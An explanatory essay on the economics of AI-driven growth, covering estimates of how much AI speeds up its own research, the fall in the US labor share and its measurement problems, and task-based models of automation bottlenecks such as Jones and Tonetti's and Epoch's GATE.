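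The two shares are different, however. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones explained that the effect of AI on research depends on how many tasks it does, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks hold up the project. Anthropic's figure covers only the first. A company could hand over a quarter of its work to AI and gain little if the rest took as long as before.

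Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May, and that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, estimated how much extra research the eightfold increase in code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, eight times the code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as much output per researcher. This estimate barely changes for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

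The estimated gain falls further if AI writes longer programs for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, although the estimate was imprecise. Adjusting for that would put the gain near twofold. Engineers may also be writing code that they would not have written by hand, because it now takes so little effort. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times and notes that others at METR disagree.

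If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs computing. With a weight of 0.55 on labor, the overall speedup is 2.8 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

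By the same method, research as a whole would double in speed once each researcher got about 3.5 times as much done, which would take about 12 times as much code. But the amount of code may become a poorer guide to the amount of research, because code takes little effort to produce once AI writes nearly all of it.

### From research effort to better AI

Code, staff and AI-led projects are all measures of research effort. That effort produces better AI, and the feedback loop sustains itself only if better AI raises research effort enough. Cunningham and colleagues express this requirement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If r is 1, those 7 points would have to triple research effort to keep the loop going, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

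For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, which implies a compound gain in output of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, tripling software efficiency would less than double research effort.

Even 9 percent is probably too high, because it is based on people's impressions of their own output and ignores the part of research effort that comes from computing. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, the gain is below 4.5 percent per point, less than a third of the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and would be about 8 percent if r were 1.9. On current evidence, AI does not yet improve itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. But these gains are averages since early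 2025, when AI gave little measurable help, and each new point on the index may now add more.

By at least one measure, AI progress has already sped up. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

That doesn't show how much AI contributed to its own progress, and neither does the rise in the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling both software efficiency and training computing every year would add about 14 points a year. Companies were already tripling their computing and their staff, so we'd expect most or all of the 16-point rise since February 2025 even without self-sustaining acceleration. Faster progress could come from AI doing more of the research, but also from larger training runs or better data. Separating these would require figures that companies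 mostly don't publish, including how much computing they used to train recent models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

An acceleration could also stay confined to AI research. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making a training program run faster. On one such test, Anthropic's models achieved a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. But if such programs accounted for half of the computing needed to build a model, making them infinitely fast would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other half.

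Skill at improving algorithms might not carry over to other work, either. Cunningham and colleagues show that software efficiency could keep accelerating while the abilities that matter for the rest of the economy do not. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the automated shares outside software research would then stay low. If those shares were near zero and r were at 1 or below, even fully automating software research would not produce explosive growth.

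## What does the labor share say about automation?

The conditions for explosive growth depend on the automated share (f) of each sector, which no statistical agency measures. Agencies do measure the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, but it is an unreliable sign of automation. Although we'd expect the owners of machines to receive more of the income when machines take over people's work, the labor share can fall without automation or stay stable despite it.

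### A constant that stopped being constant

In 1939 John Maynard Keynes noticed that workers in Britain and the United States had received a nearly constant share of income since the 1910s, and called this "a bit of a miracle". Kaldor later made it one of his facts. But Solow warned in 1958 that the constancy "may be an optical illusion", as Karabarbounis (2023) recounts in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*.

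For decades the data were mostly consistent with Keynes's view that the labor share is stable. Grossman and Oberfield put the share in US nonfarm businesses at between 63 and 65 percent for more than a century. It began to fall around 2000, reached about 56 percent in 2013 and recovered to about 58 percent by 2020.

Karabarbounis measures the US share in six ways, going back to 1929. The table shows how fast it changed, in percentage points per decade.

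| Period | Median of the six measures | Corporations only | Whole economy, with the self-employed assigned employees' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1945 | −0.5 | −3.2 | −3.9 |
| 1946–1970 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1971–1995 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 1996–2022 | −2.2 | −3.3 | −2.3 |

The labor share in corporations barely moved for half a century after the Second World War, so economists in 1990 had good reason to regard it as constant. Karabarbounis pools all the measures and finds that the share has fallen 6.9 percentage points since 1946, or 5.4 points since 1929. It fell in 16 of 20 US industries after 1987. Almost all of the overall decline happened within industries, so little of it came from the growth of industries with low labor shares.

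Other countries show the same pattern. In the 27 countries with data since 1980, the median fall in the labor share is 6.7 points. Among the world's 16 largest economies, the share has risen only in Brazil, the United Kingdom and Russia. Karabarbounis argues that the declines in such different countries probably have related causes.

The official US labor share has since fallen to 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5. It peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau first reported 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr still used that figure in a November speech, but revisions to the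 national accounts have raised it to at least 53.0.

### How much of the fall is accounting?

A self-employed person's income is partly pay and partly a return on capital. An Uber driver, for example, supplies both the driving and the car. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees, while Karabarbounis prefers to assume that labor's share of their income is the same as elsewhere in the economy. Suppose a driver makes $50,000 in 2,000 hours, employees earn $20 an hour and the labor share elsewhere is 60 percent. The first method counts $40,000 as labor income and the second $30,000. Since 1946, the US labor share has fallen by 9.3 percentage points under the first method and by 6.5 under the second.

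Business owners also have some freedom in how they label their income. Changes in US tax law encouraged many of them to turn ordinary corporations into partnerships and similar firms, and to take as profit what they might otherwise have paid themselves as wages. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this relabeling explains about a third of the decline in the labor share. But other errors make the decline look smaller than it is. US multinationals book some profits in low-tax countries, and counting those profits at home would make the fall between 1987 and 2008 almost a percentage point larger.

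Housing generates almost no labor income, and much of the income it does generate is imputed rent, the rent homeowners are treated as paying themselves. Excluding housing reduces the fall in the labor share since 1946 to 4.5 percentage points.

Depreciation has grown because software and computers lose value faster than buildings do. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 60 and loses 10 to depreciation. The gross labor share is 60 percent, and the net share, which is wages divided by the 90 left after depreciation, is 67 percent. If wages fall to 57 and depreciation rises to 15, the gross share falls to 57 percent but the net share is still 67 percent. Some economists find that the US net share is within its historical range, though others find a marked decline in both the gross and net shares.

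The measured labor share also depends on how statisticians treat software and other intellectual property. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100, buys software for 10 and pays 60 in wages. Its output is 90 and its labor share 67 percent if the software counts as a running cost, but 100 and 60 percent if it counts as an investment. US statisticians used to treat such spending as a running cost and now treat it as investment, and one study that Grossman and Oberfield review attributes much of the reported decline in the labor share to this change. Karabarbounis defends the new treatment because software keeps earning income for its owners.

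Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and customs duties, matter most for the past few years. The Bureau includes them in output even though neither workers nor owners receive them. Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 55 and these taxes take 7. The official labor share is 55 percent, but it would be 59 percent if output excluded the taxes. If a new tariff adds 1 to both output and these taxes, the official share drops to 54.5 percent, while the share without the taxes stays at 59 percent.

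Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) makes this correction. The corrected share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but it has not fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The analysis ends with the first quarter of 2026, so it could miss a very recent change.

Growth models describe production, so the labor share measure that suits them best includes depreciation, which uses up real resources, and excludes taxes on production. By that measure, the labor share has fallen since 2000, but the decline predates today's AI systems. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr also finds a downward trend after adjustments.

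### Automation, market power or trade?

Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible cause of the labor share's decline, but acknowledges that economists have no strong consensus. Between 2001 and 2021, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics in the US fell by 52 percent, while food prices rose by 59 percent and education prices by 75 percent. Cheaper machines lower the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is. But if machines take over tasks that only people could do before, the labor share falls whatever the elasticity is, at least until something offsets the fall.

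Labor's share of income can also fall without any firm replacing workers with machines. Suppose one company makes shirts entirely by machine, another makes them entirely by hand, and neither can change its method. If the machines improve, the first company takes customers from the second, and labor's share of the industry's income falls. Large companies do in fact tend to have lower labor shares than small ones, and they have been gaining market share.

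Higher markups can reduce the labor share even if workers' share of costs stays the same. If workers receive 70 percent of a firm's costs, they receive 64 percent of its revenue when it charges 10 percent more than cost, and 58 percent when it charges 20 percent more. One influential study estimates that US markups rose from about 20 to 60 percent in forty years. Other things equal, that would have cut the labor share by a quarter, much more than it fell. Karabarbounis believes that markups have risen, but by much less. His earlier work with Brent Neiman attributed about half of the global decline in the labor share to markups and half to cheaper capital goods.

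In principle, we can tell the two causes apart by where the income went. If machines replace workers, capital costs should be a larger share of income. If firms raise prices further above cost, the shares going to workers and capital should both fall, and the share going to pure profit should rise. Investment rates and the ratio of capital to output stayed fairly stable while the labor share fell, which suggests that the pure profit share rose. But income from software, brands and know-how that statisticians don't count as capital would also look like pure profit.

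Globalization is another possible explanation for the fall in the labor share, since US industries that faced the largest increases in imports also had larger falls in their labor shares. But if rich countries had simply moved labor-intensive work to poorer ones, the labor share should have risen in the poorer countries, and it fell in China, India and Mexico. Explanations based on weaker unions have a similar problem, because the share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers a large and fairly stable part of the workforce.

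Grossman and Oberfield observe that the published explanations together account for the decline in the labor share many times over. They suspect double counting. If cheaper computing both replaces workers and helps large firms dominate their markets, a study of automation and a study of market power may both count the same effect. Most studies also compare industries or regions, so they miss anything that raises the labor share everywhere at once. Studies that find a reason for the decline are also easier to publish than studies that find an offsetting force.

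### Why didn't the share collapse long ago?

The fall in labor's share of income is small compared with what automation might have caused. In Zeira's simple model, each new wave of automation should have permanently reduced that share, yet workers still receive more than half of income.

In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu distinguish two kinds of progress in machines. Automating additional tasks raises the capital share, while improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it if tasks are complements.

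A simple version of their argument takes only a few steps. Let L be the number of workers and M the amount of work that machines can do, measured in workers. Twice as many machines, or machines twice as good, double M. Each automated task then gets M/f of machine work, and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) of human work. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5. A task supplied in twice the quantity then sells for a quarter of the price, so it earns half as much in total. This means an automated task earns income in proportion to f/M and a human task in proportion to (1−f)/L. Multiplying by the number of tasks of each kind gives

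capital share ÷ labor share = [f/(1−f)]² ÷ (M/L)

The right side rises with f and falls with M. In the table, machines start with 75 percent of tasks and can do 18 times as much work as people. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Change | Automated share (f) | Machine work (M/L) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 18 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| More tasks automated | 90% | 18 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 18% |
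| Nine times as much machine work | 75% | 162 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Both | 90% | 162 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 67% |

Better machines can help workers, as in an office that once employed rooms full of clerks to do sums. When calculating machines first replace the clerks, the machines' owners collect much of what the clerks had earned. But as the machines get better and cheaper, the office spends almost nothing on sums, because it doesn't need a million times as many. Nearly all its money goes to the people who do everything else. If tasks were substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1, the office would shift its spending toward whatever the machines did best, and better machines would reduce the labor share further.

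Firms' incentives can help keep the two effects in balance. Firms have a strong reason to automate more tasks in the third row, where people are expensive and machines are cheap, and a weaker one in the second row, where wages are low and machine time is scarce. Grossman and Oberfield think stabilizing forces of this general kind, including workers learning scarce skills, probably explain why the labor share stayed constant for so long. They also saw its small recovery by 2020 as a reason not to be too pessimistic. The official series has since fallen to new lows, which weakens that argument, though tariffs caused some of the drop.

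The labor share may have avoided collapse for other reasons. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that people keep moving into new and more complex tasks as machines take over the old ones, which would explain why machines did not replace workers as they replaced horses. Karabarbounis doubts that this will continue, because AI may soon be better than people at complex tasks and at producing new ideas. Struck and Velic propose that high-quality capital stays scarce, even as capital measured by an earlier year's quality standards becomes abundant. All three accounts fit a stable labor share, so we can't determine which is right from the share alone.

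### Uzawa's theorem

Jones and Liu's argument also helps with a puzzle raised by a theorem about the standard growth model, which the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961. *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Jones and Scrimgeour, 2004) restates it more clearly. If output per worker grows at a constant rate, and capital and labor both keep constant shares of income above zero, then technology must act as if it only made workers more effective. That means we can write output as a function of capital, K, and effective labor, A × L, where L is labor and A grows as fast as output per worker.

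To see why, suppose output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. On a balanced growth path, capital per worker also grows by 2 percent. If workers didn't become more effective, there would be less and less labor for each machine, and the return on capital would fall. The return stays constant only if each worker becomes 2 percent more effective every year, so that effective labor grows as fast as capital. If technology also kept improving machines, effective capital would grow faster than effective labor, and the income shares would drift.

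The Cobb-Douglas function is not really an exception. With exponents of one-third on capital and two-thirds on labor, making machines 10 percent more effective raises output as much as making workers about 5 percent more effective, so economists can describe any progress as an improvement in workers.

For other production functions the result is strange, since so much visible progress has been in machines. Economists worked on this in the 1960s without reaching a clear answer, but the last row of the table suggests one. If M grew ninefold because the economy had 6.25 times as many machines and each was 1.44 times as good, then capital grew exactly as much as output, so its return and its share of income are unchanged. Although only the machines changed, an economist looking only at the totals would see what looks like every worker becoming 6.25 times as effective.

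Uzawa's steady-state growth theorem describes what technology must look like if growth is steady and the capital and labor shares of income both stay above zero, but it doesn't guarantee steady growth. Jones and Scrimgeour explain that they require positive shares mainly to rule out models in which output is proportional to capital, and full automation leads to that kind of model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a stable labor share once machines can do everything.

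### What a falling share would mean

Suppose automation caused the labor share's entire fall of about 7 percentage points since 1946, and that σ between tasks is 1, so that capital's share measures f. Capital's weight α would then have risen from about 0.33 to 0.40. This would have raised the left side of the condition for automated research to cause an explosion, λ/(1−α) > β, from 1.5 to about 1.7. The left side would be 1.9 if all income in the official series that doesn't go to workers were counted as capital income. With β at 3.1, the labor share would have to fall to about 32 percent to meet the condition, so the economy is far from the threshold even on the most generous reading.

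The other explanations make the decline even less relevant to a takeoff. If market power is the cause, machines are doing no more of the work than before, and α is lower than one would infer from the labor share. If firms have moved work abroad, people are still doing it. If owners have relabeled their wages as profits, production hasn't changed.

The most recent fall doesn't look much like a surge of automation either. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the official labor share fell by 1.6 percent, or about 0.9 percentage points, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 percent. For the share to fall, the price of that output must have risen faster, by about 4 percent, which means pay outpaced prices by only about half a percent. Output per hour grew at close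 to its long-run average, but pay grew unusually slowly relative to prices. Tariffs may have caused some of the rise in prices.

AI could also lower the labor share before it replaces many workers. Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that spending on data centers is crowding out housing and factories, which employ far more people per dollar invested. This would reduce demand for labor even if AI replaced no workers.

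A handful of companies could also account for most of the change in the labor share. Suppose AI producers make up 3 percent of output and pay out 20 percent of it to workers, while all other firms pay out 58 percent. If the AI producers grow to 6 percent of output, the national labor share falls by about 1.1 points, even though the other firms still pay out 58 percent. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, warn that investment in the leading AI models is so concentrated that a few firms could dominate the aggregate figures. Estimates based on those figures of how easily AI replaces workers would then mostly describe AI companies.

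Cloud computing makes it harder still to see where AI is used. If an insurer buys its own AI hardware and software, the income they generate appears as capital income in insurance. If it rents the same AI through the cloud, statisticians count the fee as a purchased service, and the capital income appears at the technology company. Bontadini and colleagues recommend moving part of these fees back to the industries that use the AI before looking for signs that it is spreading.

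A stable share is just as hard to interpret. In the table, labor receives 67 percent of income both when machines do 75 percent of tasks and when they do 90 percent. Suppose machines become able to do the last 10 percent too. They can do 162 times as much work as all the people, and no task still requires a person, so labor's share falls to less than 1 percent. Output rises about 2.4-fold, while wages fall by 98 percent. A real economy would probably automate its last tasks over years, and labor's share would fall during that time.

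## How far does the work that stays human hold back the rest?

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the 1970s, but as Jones points out, people have not become 100 million times more productive. US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Computing's share of private business output has also stayed small, rising from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and then falling to 3.0 percent, as Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

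An input adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. A 100-million-fold increase over fifty years is about 37 percent a year, compounded continuously. With a 3.5 percent share, computing would have added about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth, which is a large contribution, though transistor counts surely exaggerate how fast useful computing grew. But the contribution didn't keep rising, because computing's share of income stayed small. If computing had been a good substitute for everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper, and each doubling would have added more to output than the one before.

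When tasks are complements, spending shifts instead to whatever is still scarce, as it did in the office with cheap calculating machines. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call this shift a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described how activities with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of an economy's spending. Overall growth then depends more and more on the slow activities.

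Computing's small share of income is weaker evidence for strong complementarity than it looks, though. At the pace of Moore's Law, computing grows about 3,000-fold in 23 years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5 and computers had found no new uses, that share would have fallen almost to zero, but it has fallen by less than a third since its peak. Computers did find many new uses, which would have kept the share higher. However, a σ of about 0.95 with no new uses would also fit the decline. We can infer that computing is not a strong substitute for the rest of the economy, but not how strong a complement it is.

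### Infinite software, 2 percent more output

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, AI that made software unlimited and free would make the economy only about 2 percent richer.

The reason is easiest to see at exactly that elasticity, because the production function then takes a simple form. One divided by output equals a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term shrinks in proportion as its task becomes more plentiful. A task's part of this sum equals its share of income. Infinite software removes a term that makes up 2 percent of the sum, so one divided by output falls by 2 percent, and output rises by 2.04 percent. For other elasticities below 1, if the tasks in question earn a share s of income today, output is multiplied by

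(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the result for several values.

| Share of income the tasks earn today | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti apply the second row to cognitive work. Labor receives about two-thirds of income, and they suppose that half of this pays for work a remote employee could do on a computer. If σ is 0.3, infinite productivity at that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. This result matches the third row with σ at 0.2.

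These are one-time gains, and an economy would take years to realize them. Spread over twenty years, a gain of 35 percent adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would nearly double the American rate. An eightfold gain adds about 11 points. So automating half the economy could produce two decades of good growth or a takeoff, depending on a parameter that economists know poorly.

The calculation also ignores where the displaced workers go. It holds output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if everyone who did cognitive work stopped working. Suppose instead that they all moved into the remaining jobs and were just as productive there. Labor in those jobs would double. If σ between capital and labor is also 0.3, the total gain in output would rise from 19 percent to about 48 percent. If the capital used in those jobs doubled too, output would be 2.4 times its original level. Few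 economists would expect every displaced worker to be as productive in a new occupation, but even partial movement would ease the bottleneck considerably.

### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure what automation has done so far. In their model, output combines a fixed set of tasks with σ at 0.3. Either machines or people can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm hands a task to machines at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving while people mostly don't. (A college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.) TFP growth is then

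baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as higher-quality products.

To separate these parts, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines took over tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each sector, 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, the automated share (f) in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

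They also need to assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labor as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If that is right, firms first automate the tasks that people do slowly and that are therefore expensive.

When workers leave an automated task, each remaining task gets more labor, and workers appear more effective in the aggregate data. Automation of 1.7 percent a year raises their apparent effectiveness by about 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percent. Effective labor grew by 2.3 percent a year, so the baseline was at most about −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent, which leaves 1.3 points for machines. Since machines earned 35 percent of income on average, they must have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points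 a year faster than people, using unrounded figures. The gap is also at least 3 points in each of the five narrower sectors that Jones and Tonetti examine, and it is 9.5 points in computers.

In a further counterfactual, machines keep improving at the same pace but take over no new tasks after 1950. They would have become very good at the third of tasks they already did, but capital's share of income would have fallen close to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, leaving almost no benefit from further improvement. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth, and agriculture 28 percent. If machines had stopped taking over new tasks in 1987 instead, motor vehicles would have lost 57 percent and computers 20 percent.

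The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the history of automation that ChatGPT produced. If machines took over tasks at only half the estimated rate, the gap between machine and human improvement in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated rate could be too high because the task lists leave out work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, and because ChatGPT was instructed not to neglect tasks that machines now do entirely. The figure also depends on the assumed σ. With σ at 0.5, the lost growth comes to 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen without new automation.

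The figure also depends on how long automation's effects are counted. By Jones and Tonetti's own account, the act of switching tasks to machines contributed nothing to growth, and the loss is large only because a freeze in 1950 leaves seventy years for its effects to build up. They compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies, where the answer depends on whether Google still counts as new in its twentieth year. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution at "around half".

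### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, set β at 3 and let machines take over both research and production tasks. They run it once with machines improving as fast as they have across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

If past trends continue, growth rises almost imperceptibly. In figures that Jones presented in May 2026, output per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 percent above by 2060. If Moore's Law applies everywhere, by 2040 growth reaches 13 percent a year and output per person is 3.2 times its old trend. In the March draft of the paper, income in that scenario becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

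That fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, which didn't happen, so its dates are better read as the number of years after all machines start improving like computers. Even then, the explosion takes about four decades.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In an intermediate case, the human fraction keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. When machines improve at their historical pace, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so growth data from the coming decades would not show which one the economy was on.

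In the in-between case, the difference between the fast and slow scenarios comes down to one number:

(human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ growth of total output

The sum measures how much further growth each percentage point of growth produces, and if it exceeds 1, growth explodes. It is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or close to 1, for private business and about 2 for computers. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value for private business is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually climb to 19 percent a year, although extremely slowly. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same formula would give 1.3, and growth would explode. The economy is apparently very near the borderline, and the measurements are far too imprecise to show which side it is on.

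Jones and Tonetti's estimates have changed across successive drafts. In January 2026, they put private business *above* the borderline, and estimated that machines improved at least 5 points a year faster than people and that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth since 1950. They warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the weak point in their results. By March, the estimated gap between machines and people had fallen to 3.6 points a year, and the share of TFP growth lost without further automation to 87 percent. In the scenario with Moore's Law everywhere, projected growth in 2040 rose from just under 10 percent in the March draft to 13 percent in the May draft. The slow start appears in every draft, with output in the historical scenario between 13 and 19 percent above trend in 2060.

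### How strong are the complements?

The value of 0.3 for σ between tasks is an assumption, which Jones and Tonetti support with estimates of a different quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor. When machines get cheaper, firms can buy more output from the tasks machines already do, and they can give machines new tasks. The capital-labor elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so the capital-labor elasticity should be an upper limit on σ.

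Most estimates of that upper limit are low. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 survey in which Sebastian Gechert and others combine many published estimates and argue for an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021. The best-known exception is Karabarbounis and Neiman, who compared countries and found that labor's share fell more where investment goods became cheaper, which implies a capital-labor elasticity of about 1.25.

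Estimates of 0.4 and 1.25 for the capital-labor elasticity could both be right in a task-based model, though they would conflict in a model where capital and labor are the only inputs and nothing else changes. Cheaper machines mostly do more of their existing work over a few years, but over decades they also take over new work. That can push the capital-labor elasticity above 1 even if tasks are strong complements. The high estimate is therefore compatible with an elasticity between tasks (σ) of 0.3, but an upper limit of 1.25 on σ rules out very little.

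Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work would describe only small changes around today's economy. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to an essay on the growth effects of automating remote work, argues that even if this elasticity is high today, it may not stay high once remote work becomes very abundant. Some stages of production may be able to absorb far more remote work than others. A hospital can replace many appointments with online diagnosis, but surgery still needs surgeons and beds. An elasticity measured while the easy replacements are still available could therefore understate the later bottlenecks.

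### Why GATE finds the bottlenecks weak

Epoch AI's model *GATE* contains the same kind of bottleneck but gives nearly the opposite result. In GATE, investment buys chips and research, which determine how much effective computing power the world has. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and supplies more digital workers for each task. The extra output funds more investment. An imaginary planner who cares about people's consumption, now and later, decides how much to invest.

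Potlogea and Ho (2025) call Baumol effects "overrated" in *AI and explosive growth redux*, based on simulations with the GATE model. With GATE's standard settings, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. GATE's substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6 between labor tasks, so the tasks are complements, though weaker ones than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

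The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because they differ mostly over how fast automation proceeds. Suppose workers are spread evenly over all tasks, machines then provide unlimited output in 30 percent of them, and the displaced workers move to the rest. The combined output of all labor tasks rises about 2.5-fold if σ is 0.6 and 1.7-fold if σ is 0.3. Both gains are finite, and in both cases growth stops when automation does. But a 2.5-fold gain is enough for five years of 20 percent annual growth, if capital keeps up. At the historical rate of automation, machines would need 21 years to take over 30 percent of the remaining human tasks, and the 1.7-fold gain would come to only 2.4 percent a year.

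GATE's fast growth comes from investment on a scale that nobody has attempted. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and world growth would reach 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth forecast extremely unlikely to come true. They tried to lower the model's growth rates by assuming that displaced workers never find other tasks, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. With all three assumptions, growth is still 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

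Potlogea and Ho worry that adding still more obstacles would force the model to give the answer they wanted. That worry is fair, but GATE leaves out several obstacles that matter here. It does not model robotics, although about half of the work in question is physical. It also omits market power and the delay while firms learn to use what AI can already do. In one respect it understates growth, because productivity in the model improves only through AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that people should not be confident either way.

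GATE holds fixed how well people and AI complement each other. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects that this is not a technological constant, and that many of GATE's predictions might change if it shifted over time or varied across the economy. For example, AI that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later version might supervise or replace that professional. Jones and Tonetti's model also keeps σ fixed, so the criticism applies to it too.

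### Could the bottlenecks give way faster than before?

When income shares are stable, automation adds roughly the automation rate divided by 1−σ to growth in income per person. To get 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year if σ is 0.3, or 12 percent if σ is 0.6. The highest such rate for any sector in Jones and Tonetti's data is 4.2 percent, in computers.

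Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that this record will be broken. Earlier machines each did one job, so engineers had to automate tasks one by one. General-purpose AI learns skills that carry over between tasks, and the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, contain almost none of its effects. Jones and Tonetti list work they expect to stay human for decades, including calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

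How far human work holds back the rest depends more on robots than on software, since AI has already improved fastest at work done on a screen. Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of slow progress. One won a desert race in 2005, but more than twenty years later they still account for only a small share of the world's traffic. One slow technology doesn't prove much about a more general one, but driving is among the simpler physical jobs, so harder ones may take longer to automate.

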